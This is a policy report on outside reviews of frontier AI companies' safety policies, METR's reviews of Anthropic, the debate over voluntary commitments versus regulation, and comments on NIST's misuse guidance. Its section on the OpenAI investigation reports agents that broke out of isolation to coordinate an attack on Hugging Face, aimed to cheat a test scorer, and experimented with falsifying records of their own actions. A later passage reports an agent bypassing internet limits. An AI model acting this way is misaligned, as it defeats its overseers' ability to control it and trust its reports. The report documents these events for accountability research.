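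No existing type of firm suits the job well. The Big Four accounting firms have checked compliance in many industries, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models, but in 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and attorney-client privilege can protect what they find, which may encourage a company to be frank but doesn't help the public. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combinations, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluator. (One of the paper's authors works at METR, which would be a candidate for the second role.)

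The reviewer could draw on four kinds of evidence. Structural evidence, such as the organisation chart, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports on how it carries out its policies. Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical evidence comes from the models, the code and the monitoring systems, and is probably the only kind that would have revealed the classifier gap.

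A reviewer can check compliance against the policy as written or first turn the policy into a list of controls, which are specific measures that someone can verify are in place. For Anthropic's duty to give its unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, the control might be a distribution list that a named person must complete within a week, and the reviewer would inspect the list and the access log. This works much less well for a duty to keep risk "acceptable", because someone must first decide what "acceptable" means. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers report every commitment that is too vague to check, which would give the company a list of things to fix in the next version of its policy.

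They offer three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluator | Accounting firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | It carries on as planned | It holds back some steps until it complies on a few central points | It holds back some steps until it complies on the central points |
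| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist package is cheap enough for a small company but of little use to outsiders. The public would learn only that accountants had looked at some documents, and the company could advertise that it had been reviewed even if it had failed. The second package is the minimum an outsider would need to move a duty from class (d) to (a) or (b), but only if "the overall result" includes results for individual duties. Anthropic already promises a procedural check about once a year, which matches the second package on timing but leaves out substantive outcomes.

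Outside reviews create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR, which reviews AI companies, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

Staff may also withhold information from a reviewer because they fear retaliation or stand to gain when the company's value rises, though they sometimes tell reviewers things they never told their managers. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would be especially important at a company about to sell shares, where one bad finding could cost every shareholding employee money.

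### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* corrected the impression that METR had audited AI companies, describing its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. METR's later reviews are more formal, but in them it mostly judges whether Anthropic's evidence supports the company's conclusions about risk, and only occasionally checks whether the company did what its policy requires.

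The first such review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see the text withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, and asked for more analysis in places.

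The next review was less favourable to Anthropic. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. After Anthropic drafted changes, METR reviewed the new draft and published both versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differ (METR, 2026). Other reviewers could copy this practice, because it lets readers see which criticisms led to changes. If a reviewer publishes only a final, favourable version, readers can't tell whether the company improved its evidence or the reviewer gave way.

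In October METR published a much lighter review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the facts behind it. Thezvi summed up their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

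The latest assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), involved the deepest access. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though they disagreed somewhat among themselves.

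This work led to a third dispute, over whether models had already crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and that Anthropic would soon report on where it stood against its scaling policy. Anthropic made its declaration to the securities regulator five days later, but the declaration was based partly on future models,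 so it did not settle what the July models could do.

A finding that a crossing was "plausible" does not establish a breach. If the models did cross the threshold in July, any duty attached to it applied from then, and Anthropic recognised that duty nearly four months late. METR had more access than any previous outsider and still could not determine whether the models had crossed, which suggests that the threshold itself is as much of an obstacle as the secrecy around it.

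### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing a large group of its agents on hacking tasks, the agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

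OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

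Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the weaknesses of their evidence. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers also ran on. The agents they used made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators also could not rule out that the agents they used had lied to them.

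OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered. The investigation left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework before the attack or fixed the problem afterwards. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and editorial independence.

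The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and on the last visit it supplied more data to fill gaps they had identified. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants a more regular arrangement in which companies log such incidents systematically and independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

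### What can compromise a reviewer

Payment is the most familiar threat. Auditors want to keep large clients, and Homewood and colleagues warn that this can make them too generous. METR avoids the problem by relying on donations and refusing payment from AI companies. It also turns down donations from people who work at frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which came to about $400,000 in credits for the OpenAI investigation. METR gained little from those credits because they went into analysing OpenAI's own data. But it also uses free credits in its other research, which would suffer without them.

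Losing access would hurt reviewers more. A company with no legal duty to admit them can choose not to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few reviewers would admit this, and there is no reason to think that others feel the pressure less. Donations don't remove the pressure, because reviewers still need access to do their work.

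Confidentiality terms decide how much of a review the public can check. They varied a good deal across METR's work between August and November 2026:

| | OpenAI agents' attack | Anthropic on misalignment | Anthropic's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Internal Risk Report only | About 11 weeks of internal data, staff interviews |
| Company's rights | Redact non-public information | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
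| What it removed | Some numbers and training details; all but 30 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review over which it had the strongest rights, but those reviewers had seen very little secret information. Deeper access gives reviewers better grounds for their conclusions and gives the company more to remove, so the best-informed review can also be the hardest for others to check.

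McCandlish accepted that the redactions had this effect. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would redact the same passages. METR partly addresses this by telling readers how much they are taking on trust. It lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it secured the right to state whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

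METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving the participating companies no right to approve the published text. It still warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six internal levels of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models at the most restricted level. The levels also cover METR's funding and its relationships with companies, so outsiders may not see every tie relevant to a review.

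Shared funders are a less direct threat. Coefficient Giving, which funds GovAI, also gave money to the Alignment Research Center when METR was still a project there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, led Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and Coefficient Giving is not among the donors that METR names. But the people who write scaling policies, study them and pay for the studies often come from the same small circle.

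People also move between these jobs. Some of GovAI's alumni work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a researcher who hopes for such a job has a reason to soften criticism of a possible employer. American accounting law requires a cooling-off period to address a similar problem. An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A nonprofit could adopt a similar rule, and could meanwhile disclose in each review whether any of its authors had worked for the company or applied for a job there.

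### How far companies have carried out the September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic has done more so far to keep that promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Homewood and colleagues also think a reviewer should not sell the company other services, which is worth checking for any large consulting firm.

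METR's November reports are mildly encouraging because METR published uncomfortable findings in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's co-founder responded by endorsing many of them. The reports are not evidence that the new arrangement works, however, because McCandlish described the project as separate and said it began well before the pledge.

There is less public evidence that OpenAI has acted on its pledge. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The two had inside access, but only to one system and for a limited time, whereas an embedded evaluator should be able to choose what to look at next. The exercise also closely resembled the test METR ran at Anthropic in March,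 months before anyone made a pledge.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards, channels for reporting a failed check and an obligation to fix what it reveals. Anthropic's policy allows it to ignore a reviewer's recommendations. METR can now watch the company more closely than any outsider has before, but if it found that Anthropic had broken a commitment, its main recourse would be to publish the finding, without any parts Anthropic had the right to redact.

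## Deciding whether to improve voluntary policies, write them into law or oppose them

People who accept the same review of a company's scaling policy can still disagree about how to respond. If the review finds that the company released a model before the safeguards in its policy were ready, one adviser might recommend clearer wording in the next version, while another might ask a legislature to make the commitment enforceable. A third might argue that the company should not have been building the model at all, and that a better policy would only make it easier to continue.

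This disagreement took shape in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic and ARC Evals published the idea of scaling policies and just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. People on every side made predictions, and some of these can now be checked against three years of events.

### Three positions

The case for voluntary policies is that people can agree on a rule without agreeing about the danger. Someone who wants a moratorium and someone who thinks it is too early to worry can both accept that a company should stop if its model shows a dangerous ability. The tests will halt development if the fears are right and let it continue if they are overblown. METR, then still ARC Evals, added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate", which is hard to meet because the tests are still so uncertain. It also argued that a policy forces a company to decide in advance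 which safeguards it needs most.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) supported voluntary scaling policies, although he would have preferred a worldwide pause that included work on better chips and algorithms. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built very powerful systems soon. He feared that campaigning for a full pause would produce only a partial one. If a government banned large training runs while companies kept collecting chips and improving their algorithms, progress after the ban ended could be faster than if there had never been one. He thought a conditional pause was more likely to win wide support. He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

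Others valued the policies mainly as a draft of future law. Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the design, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could greatly reduce risk and make a pause more likely. He didn't expect every company to adopt one voluntarily, so he thought governments would still have to regulate. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent proposal, and called enacting good scaling policies a necessary first step. In practice this view differs from ARC Evals's mostly in whether a team spends its time on the next version of a company's policy or on a bill.

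Opponents thought the policies would excuse the scaling they were meant to control. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, objected in *Taking control*, written for the British summit, that scaling policies presume AI is safe until auditors show it is dangerous. He wanted governments to forbid the largest training runs instead. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, argued in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He thought the policies contained useful ideas but lacked a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, which is where other dangerous industries start. He asked companies to rename them "voluntary safety commitments" and to say in each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

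People who oppose the policies can still find them useful. A company that lists the conditions under which it would stop has at least accepted that such conditions exist, and campaigners for a halt can quote the list back to it.

### Who has to prove what

One rule stops development when tests show danger, and another allows it only when the company shows safety. The two lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but with AI it usually isn't. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his defence of Anthropic's rewrite, calls cases where the evidence shows neither danger nor safety the "grey zone". Anthropic applied its level 3 protections because it was unsure of the risk, and more than nine months later, after a good deal of work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high. A company in that position could not go ahead under Miotti's rule,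 but ARC Evals's would let it release the model once the safeguards were in place.

Miotti's account of the policies was somewhat unfair. ARC Evals asked companies to set limits at the point where observations suggested that further scaling "strongly might be" unsafe, which is well short of proof, and in 2025 Anthropic acted on doubt alone. He also complained that a policy need not specify whether the company would pause, but Anthropic's first policy did. However, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it resolved its doubts in its own favour, which fits his description quite well.

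Campos's complaint about the lack of numbers has held up better. In its first policy, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand, since the first two would be alarming. For comparison, American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to limit the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per year. Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a level 3 model would cause human extinction. Several gave more than 1%, and some as much as 5%.

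That was an informal survey of people who probably shared his worries, and he doesn't say how many he asked. Companies have run models under level 3 protections for about eighteen months, but getting through that time safely is hardly evidence against even the highest estimate. If the true risk were 5% a year, the chance of getting through eighteen months safely would still be about 93% (0.95^1.5).

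Requiring companies to prove that AI is safe would currently amount to a halt, as would Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. Campos admitted that safety is demanding, but denied that this was a good reason to lower standards when billions of lives were at stake. In 2026 Karnofsky objected on political grounds, saying he had overestimated policymakers' appetite for assuming that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. His objection is a reason to expect the stricter rule to fail, but it has no bearing on whether the rule is right. An adviser who rejects the rule should say whether they think it is wrong or expect it to fail.

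### Does a weak promise help or delay a law?

In 2023 Karnofsky thought voluntary policies were unlikely to hurt the chances of regulation much. If there was strong political support for regulation, governments would treat the industry's existing commitments as a minimum. If there wasn't, industry standards that included a conditional pause would be much better than nothing. Campos expected companies to promote a weak version of these policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation. He thought policymakers would accept it because strong and weak policies differ in technical details.

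Hubinger commented on Campos's essay that almost all of it was about whether current policies were sufficient. He agreed that they weren't, but thought the real dispute was about their effect on law. He expected early rules to make better ones easier to pass, and AI's growing economic importance to keep giving governments new chances. He thought Campos would be right only if AI advanced too fast for governments to get a second chance. Campos had asked for an example of any industry that raised its standards substantially within five years; aviation took decades and learned from crashes.

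| Who | Expectation in 2023 | Record to November 2026 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | More than one developer would soon have a reasonably strong policy, and outside criticism would improve it | Twelve companies had policies by December 2025, but at least three later weakened theirs | Half |
| ARC Evals | Regulators would build on the companies' experience | California, New York and the EU's code of practice ask for a policy of this kind | Yes |
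| Karnofsky | Without political support, industry standards could still include conditional pauses | METR counted eight companies that had committed to stopping development; Anthropic then withdrew its promise | Partly |
| Campos | Companies would not adopt ambitious policies without government pressure | The best policy scored 34% on SaferAI's scorecard | Probably, though the scorecard measures against an ideal like his own |
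| Campos | Lawmakers would accept a weak version | The laws let companies choose much of the content | Largely |
| Hubinger's reply | New chances to legislate would keep coming, and early rules would lead to better ones | The chances came, but the better rules mostly have not | Half |

The same laws are evidence for both ARC Evals's position and Campos's. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that a requirement to have a scaling policy is a large part of the most promising regulation, but that no law had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. He concludes that lawmakers can much more easily require what companies already do. If so, the surest way to a better law is to improve company practice first. But each promise a company drops also leaves lawmakers with one fewer to point to as normal practice. Nobody knows what California would have passed if no company had had a policy,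 so we can't tell from the laws whether voluntary promises helped or hindered legislation.

### What the policies changed inside Anthropic

The effect of voluntary policies on the companies themselves is better evidence in their favour. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without something very like its scaling policy. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy. It also gave staff in many departments a shared reason to help with work that was nobody's first priority, such as dealing with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked.

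Karnofsky helped to run the project he is judging, and even he is unsure that the result was worth the effort. A critic replying to him estimated that about ten hours' work is still enough to get round any model's restrictions, but admitted spending only about five hours on the question. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to invest more in security, but perhaps too much in protecting model weights and too little in duller measures that help against many kinds of attack.

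Opponents were right about the promise to pause. The same critic recalls telling Anthropic's staff that they could not secure their systems against state hackers and would change the requirement before they had to meet it, which is what happened. By the critic's account, employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Such recollections should be checked against records from the time. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a reader commenting on thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand. Calling the policy empty is also an overstatement if Karnofsky is even partly right about jailbreaks.

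Karnofsky now writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post doubted that his views had been so consistent, noting that he had written a report in favour of if-then commitments. In 2023 he called wide agreement on conditional pauses "extremely valuable", but he hoped the agreement would lead to regulation, so his two statements are compatible. Many readers, and evidently some of Anthropic's staff, had understood something stronger.

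### Can a company hold back while its rivals do not?

ARC Evals made an exception for a company whose rivals are more dangerous. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and objected that any company could invoke it, because none thinks of itself as the bad one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would say that they have to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say that they are preventing a concentration of power.

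By 2026 Karnofsky had also concluded that companies would not keep promises to stop unilaterally, but he wanted them to drop those promises, whereas Campos wanted governments to step in. Karnofsky argues that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would help them recruit and raise money. A company in the lead is also more credible when it proposes that everyone stop than one that has fallen behind. Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

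Within six months OpenAI did something close to this. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training more widely after an agent in training got past limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In November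 it delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's August decision looks much like what ARC Evals had designed. The company's policy requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI treated doubt about whether a model was Critical as enough reason to act, and it stopped work where the safeguards fell short. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face a month before, so it had strong reasons to stop even without a policy. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would keep its promises when it didn't want to pause. The pauses with a stated length were also short. Karnofsky thought that securing model weights against state hackers might require a pause of years. Nothing on that scale has happened, so his prediction has mostly held.

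Opponents can point out that the companies stopped only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as one would expect from a rule that requires stopping only once danger appears. The damage was small enough to learn from, but Miotti was worried about a first accident that nobody could recover from. Supporters of voluntary policies can reply that competition doesn't make stopping impossible. That is true of stopping for a few weeks, but nobody has tested whether companies would stop for longer.

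### Two agreements without penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, followed that summer's break-ins, some of which the targets never noticed. The business news site PYMNTS reports that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Outsiders may therefore learn only that an audit took place, as in the weakest compliance review package that Homewood and colleagues described. Bank regulators had started to act on AI-driven attacks months earlier. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves, whereas the accord left the companies building the models to police themselves.

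The accord is some evidence against Hubinger's forecast, because the break-ins gave Washington an unusually good opportunity to legislate and it produced another set of promises instead. The accord also closely matches Miotti's 2023 description of a failed summit, at which governments would endorse measures that "rely on companies to govern themselves" and lack proper enforcement. But it doesn't show that the earlier promises caused the failure to legislate, because a government reluctant to regulate might have done nothing without them. Companies that have agreed to audits will also find it harder to argue that a law requiring audits is impractical.

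The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came six weeks later, on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing for their systems, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, also listed better sharing of alerts after serious incidents as a priority.

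CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement. Mistral's record supports the criticism. It had promised under the Seoul commitments to publish a safety policy by early 2025, but METR found none that December. Mistral was still able to sign the new declaration alongside companies that had kept the earlier promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions. A signatory that fears being overtaken would therefore gain little reassurance even if all the other signatories kept their word.

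### What a team can ask for

A team can comment on a policy without settling the whole dispute. In 2023 Campos, an early critic of voluntary policies, proposed that each company publish, alongside its own promises, the rules it thinks would be sufficient if governments enforced them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause but includes a list of this kind, which Karnofsky wants governments to be able to adopt if the political will appears.

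Campos also drafted a conditional promise that goes further than anything in Anthropic's appendix on competitors. A company would commit to those sufficient measures if every other large developer did the same, with reliable enforcement and the government's approval, because competition law might otherwise forbid rivals to agree on such limits. The promise requires almost nothing of a company until its rivals are bound as well, and it would give legislators a text that the industry had already accepted. A company that blames its rivals for its own weaker promises would have little reason to refuse, though opponents would still object that scaling continues while everyone waits.

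A team that helps improve a policy should also say plainly what its help does not mean. ARC Evals learned this from readers of its post on scaling policies. The original opening, which survives in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, called these policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe and said they should not be "unduly burdensome". When ARC Evals revised the post, it added its warning about relying on voluntary commitments and a footnote saying that its staff held differing views on regulation and pauses. A sentence or two like that at the top of a comment makes it harder for a company to present the comment as an endorsement.

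## Answering a government request for comment

Agency staff revising a draft may have dozens of comments to read. They can use a comment most easily if they can tell which passage it concerns, what to change and why.

### Writing a comment that staff can use

The first step is to find out what the agency has the power to do. The notice that opens a consultation usually names the law or order behind it, and the draft normally has a section on scope. NIST writes voluntary guidance, so it can recommend that developers let outsiders review their safety limits but can't require it. The Bureau of Industry and Security can issue binding rules, but its September 2024 proposal was only to collect information from developers, so it could not have acted on a comment asking for a ban on the largest training runs. Putting such a request on the first page may also lead a busy official to skim the rest.

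The team then picks the few points on which it knows more than the agency. Five GovAI researchers found one in NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, which defined the models it covered partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and partly by how well they perform dangerous tasks. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that at least 180 publicly released models were large enough and trained in the right way, or about 120 without narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few, if any, of these models posed serious risks, but that developers would have had trouble telling from the definition whether the guidance applied to them. They suggested naming some models that were clearly covered, such as any trained with more than 10^26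 FLOP. NIST's staff could check the estimate and use it straight away.

Each point should refer to a numbered passage and, where possible, come with replacement wording and a reason. Schuett and colleagues made about thirty recommendations, put five of them in a summary at the front, and set out their wording changes in an appendix with columns for the current text, the suggested text and the rationale. Other teams could copy this format. For example, MIRI wanted developers to be able to withdraw a released model quickly, and proposed a new practice for this under the draft's sixth objective, although NIST had already touched on the subject in Practice 6.2. In GovAI's format the request could have looked like this (the replacement and the reason are invented):

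| Passage | Current text | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 6.2, recommendation 2 | Plan responses to misuse, "such as restricting access to the model or strengthening safeguards" | Plan responses to misuse, including a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing the model and a named person who can order it | NIST mentions withdrawal only among the examples in Appendix B, and a company that first plans one after finding a danger will lose time |

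Someone who didn't write the replacement wording should check it, because an official may paste it in unchanged. One of GovAI's suggested sentences describes the most capable models as those trained with "less than" 10^26 FLOP, but the rest of the comment makes clear that this should be "more than". If NIST had copied the sentence, the stricter practices would have applied to the weaker models.

The last step is to file on time. NIST allowed 45 days for comments on the first draft, and MIRI and two industry bodies dated theirs 9 September 2024, the final day. For the second draft, NIST warned that it might not consider late comments, according to the notice on FR Tracker. It also said it could release any comment under the Freedom of Information Act, so comments should contain nothing confidential.

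### Asking for what the agency can do, or stating the larger risk

A team that thinks a draft misses the main danger has to decide how much of its comment to devote to the omission. MIRI (2024) mostly kept to what NIST could do, and did not mention its wish for an international halt to AI development. It welcomed the guidance, noted that the draft covered only deliberate misuse, and said it looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It also warned that evaluations of AI models were so uncertain that the results might not usefully inform decisions, perhaps for the foreseeable future.

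There is a good case for leaving out the call for a halt. NIST had no power to halt anything, and its staff could act on MIRI's other requests whatever they thought of a halt. But an official who read only the amendments could conclude that making them would satisfy MIRI.

A team can partly avoid this drawback by making a request that addresses the larger risk and that the agency can grant. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) accepted that the guidance was about misuse, listed five improvements to it, and then asked NIST to write a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. The request takes one paragraph and stays within NIST's powers. This approach is probably best for most teams, though a team that wants a halt should still say so in a sentence.

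### The draft guidance on misuse

NIST's AI Safety Institute released its draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), known as AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024. It was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced 270 days after President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft has seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to being open about it. Under each objective, NIST lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents that would show whether a developer had followed them.

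MIRI objected most to Practice 2.1, in which NIST asks each developer to identify the level of misuse risk that the developer "considers unacceptable". NIST says the developer should weigh benefits against risks when setting this limit and keep refining it, for instance when the expected benefits increase. A company could therefore raise its limit as its product became more valuable. MIRI replied that independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise the limits, and that qualified outsiders should ideally set or approve them. It also wanted numerical limits, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a model kills more than 1,000 people. MIRI conceded that no good methods exist yet for telling whether a company has crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it therefore asked for an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument,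 backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

MIRI's other main requests were:

- plainer statements of how uncertain tests and predictions are, and less optimistic language generally;
- firm red lines, meaning commitments to halt development or limit release if a model passes certain tests of capability;
- a record of each developer's predictions about its models' capabilities and how accurate they were;
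- releases that a developer can reverse, with a procedure for withdrawing a model that turns out to be too dangerous;
- documentation that is public unless releasing it would be dangerous.

GovAI's researchers disagreed with MIRI about numerical limits because they thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide whether a company should release a model. They wanted those decisions to depend on capability thresholds, which evaluators can check more reliably, and wanted developers to use risk estimates mainly to choose the thresholds. But they also asked for safety cases for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They asked only for internal review of these, with outside input "where appropriate", whereas MIRI wanted independent assessment.

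METR, as noted earlier, asked for more on elicitation and robust safeguards. Companies commented through their own organisations. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit, asked for four clarifications:

a) whether NIST wanted developers to measure marginal risk, with search engines and other existing tools as the baseline;

b) what kind of outside expertise developers should seek;

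c) how to balance openness about tests against the danger of helping attackers or letting the answers leak into training data;

d) how testing a bare model differs from testing a finished product with safeguards around it.

SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for carrying them out, to treat open models differently, and to give guidance to everyone in the supply chain. It pointed out that lawmakers copy NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado had done, so a regulator might later enforce practices that NIST had meant to be voluntary. Safety organisations may therefore find it worth contesting wording that seems to have little force in guidance, in case a legislature later adopts it.

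MIRI and SIIA agreed that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well and that NIST should say so throughout. From this, MIRI concluded that developers should be more cautious, while SIIA wanted NIST to ask less of them. Anyone who tells an agency that the science is weak should therefore also say what follows from it, or the comment may support the opposite recommendation. MIRI did this, writing that uncertainty "often calls for greater caution".

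### What changed in the second draft

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* came out on 15 January 2025. The table compares it with the first draft on eight of MIRI's requests. An API lets people use a model on the company's servers without getting a copy of its weights.

| MIRI's request | First draft | Second draft | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be plainer about uncertainty | Scientific challenges "can limit understanding and measurement" | Approaches are "still nascent"; some objectives may be hard to achieve fully | Partly |
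| Explain that easy tests can miss a dangerous ability | The section on challenges gives only an example of a false alarm | The same example | No |
| Let outsiders review or set risk limits | The developer sets a limit for each threat | No limit for each threat; the developer considers its own "risk tolerances" | No, weaker |
| Firm red lines | A developer may modify, delay or cancel a release | A developer may modify or delay it | No, weaker |
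| Keep a record of capability predictions | Estimates before development and measurements after it | Past risk predictions compared with the real effects of similar models, where relevant and accessible | Partly |
| Offer powerful models through an API, rather than releasing weights | Consider when releasing weights is appropriate | Consider using an API before releasing weights | Mostly |
| Have a procedure for withdrawing a model | Planned responses include restricting access; withdrawal is an option at "significant" risk | Planned responses are better safeguards; withdrawal is an option at "sufficiently extreme" risk | No, weaker |
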